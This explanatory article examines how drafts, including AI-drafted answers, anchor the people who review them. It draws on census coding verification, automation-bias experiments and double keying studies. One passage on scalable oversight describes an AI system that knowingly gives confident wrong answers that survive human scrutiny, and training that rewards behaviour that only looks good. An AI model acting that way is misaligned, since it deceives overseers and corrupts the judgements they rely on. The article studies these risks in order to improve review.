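# How AI-Drafted Answers Anchor the People Who Review Them

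## What does it mean for a draft to anchor a reviewer?

When someone reviews AI work, anchoring is the pull that the answer already on the screen has on their judgement. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which 2,784 paid online participants checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. One screen showed a table from a company called Jelmoli under the words "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant had to mark that figure correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 means indirect emissions along a company's value chain, such as business travel.) Someone given the same table without the AI's figure, and asked for the 2020 Scope 3 emissions, would have to look for the number. The participant has the same evidence and the same right answer to reach, but is looking for a reason to reject 533 instead.

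The AI's figure is a draft, meaning a first answer, code, label, transcription or report that a second party then reviews. Survey statisticians had names for the two ways of checking a draft long before AI wrote any. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) presents dependent and independent verification as the two basic procedures for checking coders, the clerks who turn written answers such as "brain surgeon" into code numbers. In dependent verification the checker can see the first answer, while in independent verification the checker answers without seeing it and someone then compares the two. Independent verification therefore requires every answer to be produced twice, which can be a lot of work. Lyberg reports that coding the 1970 Swedish census a single time took more than 300 person-years. Beck and colleagues deliberately apply the term "dependent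 verification" to AI, and their emissions task fits the older definition.

A reviewer can accept a wrong draft without being anchored by it. Anchoring is the difference between how often reviewers end up with the draft's wrong answer after seeing it and how often similar people reach that same wrong answer unaided. Beck and colleagues wrote the "AI" figures in their experiment themselves, so that they could control where the errors went and what kind they were. Participants corrected 82% of figures with a slip such as two confused digits, about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or row, and only 31% of those that broke the task's rules about which values count. Anchoring may not explain that low rate, because people who had not understood the rule might have picked the same wrong number from the table by themselves. Only a comparison group working without the AI's figure could have shown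 whether it did, and the experiment had none.

### Automation bias, and the law that names it

A draft can anchor its reviewer whether a person or a machine wrote it, but automation bias occurs only with machines. It means following a machine's output, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning, despite contrary evidence that the person had or could have found. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

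Much of the early research came from aviation, and the psychologist Linda Skitka worked on it with NASA. *Automation*, her final report on that work, separates two kinds of error. People commit an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction or warning from the machine without checking it, or despite other signs that contradict it. They commit an error of omission when the machine misses a problem and they miss it too.

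*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds of error in an experiment with software that warns of mistakes in prescriptions. Participants made errors of commission by acting on false alerts. They also made errors of omission when the software gave no alert for a real mistake, missing 28.7% more prescribing errors than in a control condition without the software.

A reviewer who accepts a wrong emissions figure in an AI-drafted report makes an error of commission, while one who doesn't notice that the report leaves out a pending lawsuit makes an error of omission. Errors of omission may be harder to avoid because nothing on the page points to the gap. The prescribing experiment weakly supports this. Participants made more omission than commission errors overall, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the three conditions.

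Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems only. Among other things, it requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which it calls automation bias. But for most of these systems, it does not prescribe a particular way of reviewing the output.

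It makes an exception for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. (EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.) Even there, both people start from the match the system proposed, and the article does not require either of them to work independently of the system.

As of December 2026, none of this is binding yet. The duties for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's briefing *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. The date for high-risk AI covered by the EU product laws in Annex I is now 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it is covered only if its design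 later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Where people review machine drafts

The emissions task is an example of labelling training data. An AI proposes labels, people correct them, and the corrected labels are used to train other models. Beck and colleagues point out that this process can reduce weeks of work to days, and that any error the reviewers leave in place passes into the next generation of systems.

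People also rate AI models' answers, and developers use the ratings to train the models further. People check the facts in AI-written text, programmers read AI-written code before it goes into a product, and many kinds of professionals sign reports that AI drafted.

In rating and fact-checking, the draft is the AI's verdict on a sentence, not the sentence itself. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Some raters worked alone, with whatever they could find online. Others also saw material from an AI fact-checker, which in different versions of the experiment included search results, quoted evidence, reasoning or a verdict. Raters have to read a sentence to judge it, but they can do so without seeing a verdict. They are then verifying the sentence independently, which is why this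 design, unlike the emissions experiment, can show how the draft affects the person.

Code and long reports are harder cases. A reviewer has to read the program to review it, and two programmers who solve the same task separately seldom write the same lines, so nobody can compare the two versions directly the way a census office compares two code numbers.

All this checking bears on a larger problem in AI safety. Scalable oversight is the name for methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily or fully check unaided. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, an account of Google DeepMind's approach, start from the premise that it is hard to supervise a system more capable than oneself, and harder the wider the gap. For sufficiently powerful systems they therefore do not rely on human overseers alone and use AI to help with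 the overseeing. Good oversight is the first step in their plan for training an aligned model, meaning one that does not knowingly act against its developers' intent, because the overseers' judgements are what the training then builds on. If those judgements are unreliable, Jain and colleagues warn, training can reward behaviour that only looks good. (They prefer the term "amplified oversight", since "scalable" could also mean checking a very large number of items.)

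An AI that helps a person judge often does so by showing its own judgement, which can anchor that person. The AI's errors may also be unusual. Shah and colleagues want to guard against a system that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, even though the system knows, in their deliberately broad sense of the word, that they are incorrect. A reviewer's record of catching ordinary slips would be a poor guide to how many of these errors the reviewer would miss.

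### Errors caught and errors left

A reviewer's miss rate, *m*, is the share of a draft's errors that the reviewer leaves in place. The false correction rate, *f*, is the share of a draft's correct entries that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Beck and colleagues call much the same things undercorrection and overcorrection.

False corrections, in which a reviewer rejects a correct answer, are easy to forget, but on a hard item they can outnumber all other responses. One of the emissions tables, from BlackBerry, came with a correct figure, but recognizing it as correct required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted it.

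The two rates combine with *e*, the error rate of the draft itself, to give the escape rate, the share of all items still wrong after review:

escape rate = *e*·*m* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

The first term counts the draft's errors that survive review, and the second counts the new errors the reviewer introduces. Suppose a draft is wrong on 5% of 1,000 items, and the reviewer misses half of those errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct entries.

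| | Draft wrong (50 items) | Draft right (950 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer leaves the entry alone | 25 still wrong | 940.5 still right |
| Reviewer changes the entry | 25 now right | 9.5 now wrong |

That leaves 25 + 9.5 = 34.5 errors, an escape rate of about 3.5%. This is a useful reduction from 5%, but more than a quarter of the reviewer's changes did harm.

This calculation holds only if whoever catches an error also enters the right answer. If one correction in ten replaced one wrong value with another, 2.5 more errors would remain and the escape rate would be 3.7%. The emissions experiment does not measure how often this happens, because participants only had to flag a wrong figure to be counted as right, and half of them never had to supply a better one.

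*m* also depends on the kind of error, so it isn't a fixed trait of the reviewer. Participants in that experiment caught most of the digit slips and few of the rule errors. An AI that stopped making digit slips would have a lower *e*, but its reviewers would probably have a higher *m*, because the remaining errors would be harder to find. Overall accuracy in an experiment is also a poor guide to accuracy in an office. Accuracy among the emissions checkers was about two-thirds, but four of the seven scored figures were wrong, a far worse draft than most organisations would accept. The separate rates are more useful, provided the mix of errors is similar.

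Measuring any of these rates also requires a true answer, which can be hard to establish even for an occupation code. Lyberg's working definition of the true code is the one a majority of experts choose. In the evaluation of the 1970 Swedish census, expert coders were given some of the same material twice and disagreed with themselves often enough that Lyberg called the result disturbing, since the same experts had produced the "true" codes. A measured miss rate will therefore include some cases in which the reviewer was right and the answer key was wrong.

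Two procedures that let through the same share of errors can still do unequal damage. Lyberg notes that coding errors partly cancel out when the codes are added up in a table, but systematic errors can seriously distort it. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which the errors left after people corrected machine-suggested labels were more systematic than the errors people made working alone. If that holds generally, errors that remain after people review a machine draft are less likely to cancel out than errors people make on their own.

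Someone who asks whether an AI draft helps or harms the people who review it may be asking either of two questions. The first is whether reviewers who see the draft catch fewer of the errors present, which the miss rate measures. The second is whether the final product contains more errors than it would have if people had worked without the draft, which requires comparing the escape rate with the error rate of people who start from scratch.

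In Skitka's first experiment, 80 students ran a flight simulation with 100 events, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. On six events the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that their gauges, unlike the aid, were always right. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid still did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. They got about eleven more right than the other students on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed.

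Those participants were undergraduates using a simulator, and the experimenter had set the aid to fail 12% of the time. With a worse aid, the same habits would have hurt their performance more than they helped it. In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%, so the net effect on a real ward would also depend on how often the software is right.

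## How many errors did census checkers miss when they could see the first code?

Census forms ask people to describe their work in their own words, and coders match each description to a number in a long list. In Lyberg's example, the number for "brain surgeon" is 411. If a dentist writes "brain surgeon" on the form, 411 is still the correct code, because coders work from the words on the form. Any other number, including the one for dentists, is a coding error.

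In longer codes, each digit narrows the category. A mistake in the last digit affects only the most detailed tables, but a mistake in the first can put a factory under mining in every table. Lyberg reports that error rates of 10 to 20% were not uncommon for occupation and industry. Even errors that cancel out in a national total badly distort measures of how people move between jobs. In an early study of the Swedish labour force survey, only 40% of the apparent moves between major occupation groups were real, and the rest came from coding errors.

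Offices therefore employed a second clerk, the verifier, to check the coder's numbers. Swedish statisticians more or less took dependent verification for granted until 1967, and nobody proposed an alternative when they planned the coding of their 1965 census.

The US Census Bureau already used a system in its 1960 census in which three coders worked separately and the majority decided. Minton (1965) wrote the Bureau's report on quality control in that census, *United States censuses of population and housing, 1960*. In 1969 he published an article on the errors inspectors make, which Lyberg cites. Results from the Bureau eventually reached Statistics Sweden, and people there began to question their own system.

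### The Swedish test of 1967

The Swedish study used a sample of 1965 census forms that had already been through dependent verification, drawn from areas with about 70% of the population. Three coders, picked for their skill, coded the forms again without seeing one another's answers. If at least two agreed, their code became the standard. If all three differed, an expert chose the code. Lyberg could then compare this standard with the original coder's code and with the final code after verification.

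He gives detailed counts for two items in one of the study's four subsamples. One is a person's relationship to the head of the household, which has a one-digit code, and the other is the person's industry, which has a three-digit code.

| | Entries compared | Wrong before verification | Wrong after verification | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship to head of household | 1,147 | 19 (1.7%) | 9 (0.8%) | 53% |
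| Industry | 548 | 80 (14.6%) | 53 (9.7%) | 34% |

About one industry code in seven was wrong before verification, and about one in ten was still wrong afterward. Industry had the highest error rate of any item before verification, yet the verifiers removed the smallest share of its errors. Lyberg also calculated the reduction for the other items and subsamples, and his main conclusion was that the rates "do not come close to the ideal 100 %".

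The last column is a net figure. If a verifier corrected 30 industry codes and changed three correct ones to wrong ones, the error count would fall by 27. The miss rate for industry was therefore 66% only if the verifiers introduced no new errors. Lyberg also counts replacing one wrong code with another as a failure, even though the verifier noticed the error. This is sensible for a census office, since the table is wrong either way.

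Verification cost more than 20% as much as the original coding, although the office checked some of the forms only by sample. Lyberg acknowledges that some people might call this a waste of money. He disagrees because he thinks the mere existence of a control programme has a good psychological effect on everyone involved in the coding. That may well be true, but he gives no figure for the effect.

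The study probably overstates how many errors the verifiers missed, as Lyberg points out. When two of the three skilled coders chose one industry code and the third chose the same code as the original coder, the study still counted the original code as an error and counted a miss against the verifier who let it stand. Lyberg called such cases "less serious" disagreements, but the totals include them.

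*An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, by Harris, a statistician at the US National Center for Health Statistics, describes a study of cause-of-death coding that measured how often a majority of this kind is wrong. The coders' choice was correct 98.5% of the time when all three agreed, but slightly less than 80% of the time when only two did. If Swedish industry coding was similar, some of the "missed errors" in the 1967 study were correct codes.

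There are two other reasons for caution about the sample. The subsample in the table came from forms that the office had verified in full. It did this mostly for coders who were still inexperienced, so the 14.6% partly reflects beginners' work. The household item had only 19 errors to find, so the 53% would have changed considerably if checkers had caught a few more or fewer.

Even allowing for this, the procedure worked poorly. The industry figure would approach 100% only if nearly all of the 53 remaining errors were mistakes in the standard. Lyberg says Statistics Sweden often used the rule of thumb that verifiers who can see the first code leave 50% of the errors uncorrected.

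### Was it the code on the page that misled them?

Lyberg thinks so. He writes that the verifier's judgement "is influenced by (depends on)" the number the first coder assigned.

The 1967 study doesn't show how much of the miss rate of half or two-thirds was due to anchoring because, like the emissions experiment, it had no comparison group of verifiers working without the first answer. Such verifiers would probably have reached the same wrong industry codes fairly often. The three skilled coders, working separately, all agreed on only 475 of 553 cases, or 86%. If people chosen for their skill differed on one case in seven, an ordinary verifier would have got some of those cases wrong even without seeing the first code.

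Code lists and manuals also caused errors. Statistics Sweden investigated wrong industry codes in its labour force survey and could attribute only about 24% of them entirely to the coder. Most of the errors came from the list of categories or from the aids that coders used to apply it. A verifier working from the same list would be likely to make errors in the same places, and hiding the first code doesn't remove these correlated errors.

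Later experiments support Lyberg's view more firmly. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, report that control coders in their experiments missed at least 50% of the errors. They also tested housing unit listing, in which a field worker records every home in an area so that researchers can draw a survey sample from the list. In the dependent version, workers corrected an existing list, and they added only 81% of the homes missing from it.

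The 19% miss rate is much lower than the one for coding. The two jobs are too different to compare closely, but one likely reason is that a checker can see a house that was left off the list, while a verifier can't tell that 411 is the wrong code for "brain surgeon" without knowing the code list or looking the number up.

In *Confirmation Bias in Housing Unit Listing*, Eckman and Frauke Kreuter studied the same job through an experiment with repeated listings. They concluded that people who work from an existing list show confirmation bias, a tendency to favour what the list already contains. This is better evidence about the cause than the 1967 counts because they designed the experiment to look for that bias. But it concerns houses, and we still don't know how many of the missed coding errors were due to anchoring.

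### Wrong codes accepted, right codes left alone

Harris summarises several studies at the Census Bureau and his own centre that measured both kinds of verifier error. In some cases, dependent verifiers agreed with as many as 70% of the wrong codes they saw. He describes the opposite error, changing a correct code to an incorrect one, as "almost nonexistent". The 70% is the worst result he mentions, not an average, but it is close to the Swedish figure for industry.

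The verifiers missed a large share of the errors but almost never changed a correct code. By contrast, most participants in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment rejected the one correct figure that was hard to recognise. They were online workers reviewing a draft that was wrong more often than right. Census verifiers did this work for a living and saw mostly correct codes, which may have taught them to change a code only when they were sure.

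Dependent verification seldom made the data worse. With *f* close to zero, the escape rate is roughly the draft's error rate times the miss rate, *e*·*m*, which can't be higher than *e*. The office could be fairly confident that a code had been wrong if a verifier changed it, but it learned much less when the verifier left a code alone.

This matters most when managers treat the verifiers' corrections as a count of all the errors. In the Swedish industry sample, verification reduced the number of errors in 548 entries by 27. If those were all the corrections the verifiers made, a manager looking only at the corrections would have estimated the coders' error rate at about 5%, when it was nearly 15%. An office that used such counts to decide which batches to accept would pass many bad ones.

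Harris says the studies showed dependent verification to be more effective for what he calls non-judgmental or "check" coding, such as sex, age and place of birth. Medical coding takes extensive training, and he finds that an independent system verifies it much more accurately.

He does not explain the difference, but one possible reason is that some codes are easier to check than others. If a form says "female" and the coder has entered the number for male, the verifier can see the mistake by comparing the two. Checking a medical code properly means doing most of the coding again. Lyberg describes the kind of rule that coders of death certificates follow. If diagnosis X is on the certificate, the code is 111, but a further instruction tells the coder to look for diagnosis Y and change the code to 123 if it is there. A verifier who sees X on the certificate and 111 beside it will see that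 they match, and will look for Y only if they remember the further instruction.

The centre set a looser standard for medical coding, which was much harder. *Quality Control in the Hospital Discharge Survey* (Harris and Hoffman, 1975) describes a survey in which clerks coded details of hospital patients from summaries of their records. The centre aimed to keep errors in the finished work to 1% or less for non-medical items such as age and sex, and to 6% or less for diagnoses and operations.

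The Swedish figures only partly fit Harris's distinction. Verifiers removed a larger share of the errors from household relationship, the easy item, but they still left nine out of 19. That item ended up with few errors mainly because the coders had made so few. Halving an error rate of 1.7% leaves less than 1%, which many census users could accept, but halving a rate of 14.6% would leave more than 7%. A verifier's habit of agreeing with the first code does little harm on a simple item because the first code is nearly always right.

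### Who should write the first code?

Most offices gave the first coding to their weaker clerks and had the stronger ones check it. Lyberg argues that this is the wrong way round. He imagines an office with two equally large groups of coders, one that makes errors in 20% of cases and one that makes them in 10%, and he assumes that a verifier from either group catches half of the errors. If the weaker group codes and the stronger group verifies everything, the errors left are

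20% × 0.5 = 10%.

If the groups swap jobs, the errors left are

10% × 0.5 = 5%.

The office gets half as many errors with the same staff. The stronger group would have a 10% error rate with no verification at all, and all the checking in the usual arrangement only brings the weaker group's work to that same rate.

The obvious assumption to question is that both groups catch the same share of errors. Lyberg says that the share depends on the verifier's skill, but that it was "rather stable" in the evaluation studies. In the Swedish counts, the share was 34% for one item and 53% for another, and these counts do not compare strong verifiers with weak ones.

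But the assumption doesn't have to be exactly right for the conclusion to hold. If the stronger group catches half of the errors when it verifies, the two arrangements would come out equal only if the weaker group caught none. Weaker verifiers might also change correct codes to wrong ones. With 90% of the first codes correct, they would have to spoil more than 5.5% of the correct ones to use up the five-point advantage, and in Harris's studies dependent verifiers spoiled almost none.

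Staff numbers are a more serious obstacle. Verification in the 1965 census cost only about a fifth as much as coding, which suggests that an office needs far more coders than verifiers. It may not have enough good clerks to write all the first codes, but it could still give those clerks as much of the first coding as they can manage and assign them to verification only after that is done.

Planners at Statistics Sweden heard this proposal before both the 1965 and the 1970 census. Lyberg says it met "psychological resistance among management". He does not give the managers' reasons, but people usually see checking as the senior job, and giving it to the clerks who make the most mistakes would be awkward.

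He argues more generally that "you cannot inspect quality into a material". When the miss rate is hard to change, the surest way to let fewer errors through is to make fewer, for example by simplifying the categories. In the 1970 census, coders often chose the wrong occupation for vague descriptions because the list was too detailed for what people wrote. For 1975 the office merged some neighbouring occupations, such as chemists with physicists and tailors with dressmakers. The error rate for occupation, measured after verification, fell from 13.5% to almost 8%. Merging doesn't explain the whole drop, because coders also had fewer items to deal with in 1975, but it reduced errors that a verifier might never have found.

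### Why offices went on using it

According to a 1976 Census Bureau memo cited by Lyberg, dependent verification is quick, fairly cheap and easy to fit into the normal flow of work, and it takes little clerical effort. Those advantages were large when everything was on paper, because the first coder often wrote the number on the census form itself. Before a second person could code the same form independently, someone had to cover the number or copy the form. Each coder could instead write on a separate sheet, which Lyberg considers the best of the three methods, but someone then had to match the sheets.

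Dependent verification also gives quicker feedback. A verifier who finds several mistakes in a coder's morning work can tell the coder that afternoon. Under an independent system, Lyberg says, the office tended to notice rather late that a coder's work was getting worse. Cost kept Statistics Sweden from using independent verification throughout its 1970 census, but by 1986 the agency had more or less replaced dependent verification with it.

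An office could also use each method for a different job. In the hospital survey that Harris and Hoffman describe, one coder coded a batch of about 1,000 patient records, and two others independently coded a sample of 100 of them. The centre called these two "verifiers", although they supplied codes to compare with the first coder's and, as Harris and Hoffman remark, did not verify anyone's work in the ordinary sense.

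If the first coder's sample contained too many errors, the centre rejected the batch, and a fourth person checked all of it with the existing codes in view. This was dependent checking and had the same weaknesses. Harris and Hoffman estimated the quality of the finished codes under two assumptions, that this person would leave none of the errors in a rejected batch or that a quarter would remain. Both are more optimistic than the Swedish rule of thumb that half remain. But the centre did not have to trust the fourth person's judgement, because it compared the corrected batch with the two verifiers' independent codes again and sent it back for more work until it passed.

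## Is double keying with arbitration more accurate than reviewing one transcription?

In double keying, two people type the same record without seeing each other's work, and a program compares their entries field by field. The program accepts entries that match. When two entries differ, a third person, the arbitrator, checks both against the record and chooses one, or types a new one if both are wrong.

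Double keying can reveal an error that nobody suspects. If typist A reads a badly written birthplace as "Iowa" and typist B reads it as "Ohio", the program flags the field even though both typists were sure. A reviewer who sees "Iowa" typed beside the same handwriting may find that reading convincing.

Suppose that A and B each get 5% of entries wrong, and that B is no more likely to go wrong on the entries that defeat A than on any others. When both are wrong about an entry, there is a 20% chance that they have typed the same wrong answer. The arbitrator is wrong about 10% of the entries that the program passes on. For 10,000 entries, this gives:

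| What A and B typed | Entries | Sent to arbitration | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,025 | 0 | 0 |
| One right, one wrong | 950 | 950 | 95 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 970 | 102 |

The escape rate is about 1.0%, and 9.7% of entries go to arbitration. If a reviewer checked A's work instead, missed half of its 500 errors and introduced no new ones, 250 errors would remain, or 2.5% of entries.

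### Which assumptions matter?

The escape rate depends little on the 20% chance that two wrong entries match. Even in a field with only two possible answers, where two wrong entries always match, the rate rises only to 1.2%.

The arbitrator matters much more, because the arbitrator makes 97 of the 102 remaining errors. A was right and B was wrong in 475 of the disputed entries, and the arbitrator gets about 48 of those wrong, so nearly half of the errors in the finished work were not in A's transcription. If the arbitrator got a quarter of the disputed entries wrong, double keying would be no more accurate than review.

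Arbitrators work mainly on entries that are hard to read, so a high error rate is quite possible. In *Notes from a 1940 Census Arbitrator*, Amy Johnson Crow defends her fellow arbitrators on a volunteer project but admits that one changed her "Broyle" to "Boyle" when "there was definitely an R in there". She also saw Uhrichsville, Ohio, changed to "Yrichsville".

The calculation also depends on A and B making their errors independently. Suppose the same handwriting misleads them both, so that B repeats a fifth of A's errors exactly, and their other errors are in different entries. Then 100 wrong entries match and are accepted without arbitration. The arbitrator gets 800 disputed entries and leaves 80 of them wrong, so 180 errors remain and the escape rate is 1.8%.

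Shared errors also make review less accurate, since a reviewer who would have misread the word the same way is unlikely to object to A's version. A reviewer who missed all 100 shared errors and half of the other 400 would leave 3.0% of entries wrong. Double keying would still be more accurate, but by a smaller factor.

Finally, the result depends on how many errors the reviewer misses. A reviewer who missed only a fifth of A's errors would do as well as the two typists and the arbitrator together. The field workers who corrected housing lists came close to that, but the census verifiers missed half or more of the wrong codes.

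### Three coders, then two

In the three-way system of the 1960 US census, the majority of the three coders decided each code, so nobody had to choose between two answers while looking at both. The office needed another way to settle a code only when all three differed.

Always using a third coder wastes effort, because the third cannot change the majority when the first two agree. Lyberg therefore recommends bringing in the third only when the first two disagree, as the American and Swedish censuses of 1970 did. Archives have adopted similar rules for volunteers. A talk published by FromThePage, which runs a platform for volunteer transcription, describes one at the Missouri State Archives. If two transcripts differ, the archive obtains a third and accepts it if it matches either of the others. If it matches neither, a staff member picks one of the three or types a new one.

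In the cause-of-death study that Harris describes, all three coders agreed in 90.3% of cases, and their shared code was correct 98.5% of the time. When only two agreed, their code was correct just under 80% of the time. Across both groups, the majority code was correct about 97% of the time.

The unanimous errors are more worrying because comparing the codes could not reveal them. They make up about 1.4% of all cases and nearly half of the wrong majority codes. If each coder was wrong on 6% of death certificates and the errors were independent, all three would be wrong together on only about 0.02%. The coders' errors were evidently correlated, presumably because the coders had the same training and manual and were reading the same doctors' wording. Some of these cases may have had no single right answer, since about 2% of medical descriptions in the same study did not lead to a unique code.

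Occupation coders can also agree on a wrong code. Lyberg cites a series of tests from 1977 in which an expert judged 0.7 to 1.8% of the agreed codes wrong. He is wary of the figure because it depends on one expert, and he thinks nobody codes complex material without error. Even so, he thinks independent verification usually leaves error rates that compare well with those of dependent verification.

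A majority can also overrule the one coder who got it right. In the death certificate example with diagnoses X and Y, a careful coder remembers the further instruction and changes 111 to 123. Two careless coders stop at 111 and outvote the careful one, so the office counts the careful coder's 123 as an error. US health officials tested whether poor coders dragged down good ones in this way and rejected the idea. Lyberg still thinks it must happen now and then, for instance when a census office issues a new instruction partway through and the less ambitious coders don't learn it, so he wants coders of roughly equal ability.

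In 1982 Harris's centre dropped its third coder for medical records and instead had two people code the sample, sending only their disagreements to an adjudicator. Harris calculated from the earlier figures that two coders would agree in more than 93% of cases. If the adjudicator was right in 80% of the rest, the new system would also find the correct code about 97% of the time. This change and smaller samples together cut the staff time spent measuring the quality of three medical coding operations by 75%.

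Harris's adjudicator is wrong twice as often as the arbitrator in the calculation for 10,000 entries. If the arbitration error in that calculation were 20%, double keying would leave 2.0% of entries wrong, only slightly better than the 2.5% left by the reviewer.

### What double keying asks of volunteers

FamilySearch, a genealogy organisation, relies on volunteers to turn images of old records into searchable indexes. Its established method was double keying with arbitration, which needs experienced people. FamilySearch's *The Key to Unlocking Their Stories* requires arbitrators to have indexed at least 2,000 records and asks those who have stopped arbitrating to come back.

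The choice between double keying and review depends partly on what an organisation could do with any time that review saves. Suppose that typing a page takes an hour and reviewing it takes half an hour. Double keying then takes two hours plus arbitration, while typing and review take an hour and a half, so the same volunteers could index at least a third more pages by using review. A page that nobody has indexed is probably worse for someone looking for a great-grandmother than a page with an occasional misspelling.

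### Experiments with typed data

Laboratory experiments favour double keying over checking by eye. Many of them come from the psychologist Kimberly Barchard and her colleagues at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. In one, reported in *Double Entry*, Maxim, Curtis and colleagues gave 101 undergraduates 20 data sheets with 26 items on each. The researchers had already typed the sheets into a computer with deliberate errors. One group of students typed everything again, and a program flagged the mismatches for them to correct. A second group compared the screen with the paper by eye. A third read the sheet aloud while checking the screen, and a fourth checked the screen while a partner read the sheet aloud.

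Students who checked by eye left 2.4 times as many errors as those who typed the data again. Students who worked with a partner reading aloud left 4.7 times as many, perhaps because they had to keep up with the partner's pace. Typing again took 45% longer than checking by eye.

The design helped double entry because the program flagged values outside the permitted range as well as mismatches, and a range check can find errors without a second typist. For example, *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* compared automatic filters with random spot checks of questionnaires. The age filter found 11 real mistakes in 416 entries, while the spot checks found one in 800. Maxim and colleagues do not separate the benefit of the range check from that of typing the data twice.

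The researchers had also planted the errors. A student retyping a legible sheet has no reason to reproduce a planted error, so nearly all of these errors will show up as mismatches. Errors caused by bad handwriting or a confusing instruction are less likely to show up, because the second typist faces the same difficulty as the first and may make the same mistake.

The size of the advantage also varies widely between experiments. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to double entry, visual checking or single entry. According to Maxim and colleagues, visual checking left 2,958% more errors than double entry in that experiment, or about 30 times as many, but only 20% more in a later experiment by Barchard and a colleague. Double entry was more accurate each time, but these results don't show how many errors it would prevent in a particular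 office.

*Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) is the largest of the experiments, with 412 undergraduates assigned to the same four methods. It again found double entry substantially more accurate than the rest. The researchers suggest double entry would work better if people concentrated on matching the original sheet instead of making the two entries match each other, and they propose giving the mismatches to a new person. In Maxim and colleagues' version, the student who typed the second entry also decided which entry was right, so there was no separate arbitrator.

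Clinical trials show how double entry performs under ordinary working conditions, although they usually compare it with no checking at all. *Single vs. Double Data Entry in CAST* (Reynolds-Haertle and McBride, 1992) reports that typing the data twice reduced the error rate in a large heart-drug trial from 0.17% to 0.05%, and that data entry took 37% longer. The second typing therefore removed about 70% of the errors and missed about 30%, assuming it introduced no new ones.

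*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. The average error rate was 0.29% for single entry and 0.14% for double entry. Most of those figures came from separate studies with different forms and staff, and these and other differences may have widened or narrowed the gap.

Garza and colleagues also looked at an earlier stage, in which staff read patients' medical records and decide what to put on the trial's form. The error rate there was 6.57%, more than 20 times the rate for single entry. If someone copies the wrong blood pressure from a patient's record onto the form, both typists will enter it and the program will accept it. An office with a fixed budget might do better to have two people read the medical records independently than to have two people type the form.

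Even a clear reduction in typing errors may not change a study's conclusions. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* examined four trials of a drug against intestinal worms. Double entry reduced errors, but had only a limited effect on estimates of how common infection was and on the classification of how well the drug worked.

### The errors that get past two typists

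The German Text Archive has had hundreds of millions of characters of historical German books double-keyed, mostly by non-native speakers. In *Measuring the Correctness of Double-Keying* (Haaf, Wiegand and Geyken, 2013), 22 proofreaders compared 7,208 transcribed pages from 170 of the books with images of the originals and found 830 transcription errors.

The archive's double-keyed text was 99.9909% accurate in a sample of more than 9.9 million characters, or about nine wrong characters in every 100,000. (Haaf and colleagues give the number as 11, which doesn't match their own percentage.) The accuracy was slightly higher than the 99.95 to 99.98% that companies selling double keying advertise.

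However, the proofreaders could see the transcription while they checked it. This was dependent verification, and they probably missed some errors for the same reasons that census verifiers did. If they missed half, the true figure would be about 18 per 100,000, which is still within what the companies promise. The audit shows that double keying can produce very accurate text from old books, but because it had no comparison group, we can't tell how accurate the text would have been with a single typist and a good proofreader.

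Haaf and colleagues say double keying works because two people are unlikely to make the same mistakes. The errors that the proofreaders found show where this assumption fails, since many involve letters that almost anyone might confuse. The old "long s" looks very like an f, and in the heavy German typeface Fraktur, u looks like n and B looks like V. One such slip turned *Aufsatz* (essay) into *Aussatz* (leprosy). A spelling checker would not have caught it, since both are real words.

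The typists sometimes introduced errors by correcting misprints. In 1811 a printer mistakenly set "drs" for "des", and the transcription has "des", although the archive wanted the text exactly as printed. Both typists may have made the correction without noticing, in which case the program had no difference to flag.

Older books had more errors, with about 28 wrong characters per 100,000 in books printed between 1780 and 1799 and about two in those from 1840 to 1859. The archive now uses these findings to warn typists about easily confused letters and to search for strings that rarely occur in German, such as "cb" where the book has "ch". These searches can find errors that both typists made, which comparing their two versions cannot reveal.

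Some projects overlook this limit when they report their error rates. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* describes a health study at four sites where the initial error rate, measured by double entry, was between 0.02% and 2.12% of variables. After a supervisor confirmed and corrected the errors, the reported rate was 0% at every site. That figure can only mean that no known mismatches remained, because an entry would count as correct if both typists had read a 7 as a 1.

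### When seeing earlier transcriptions helped

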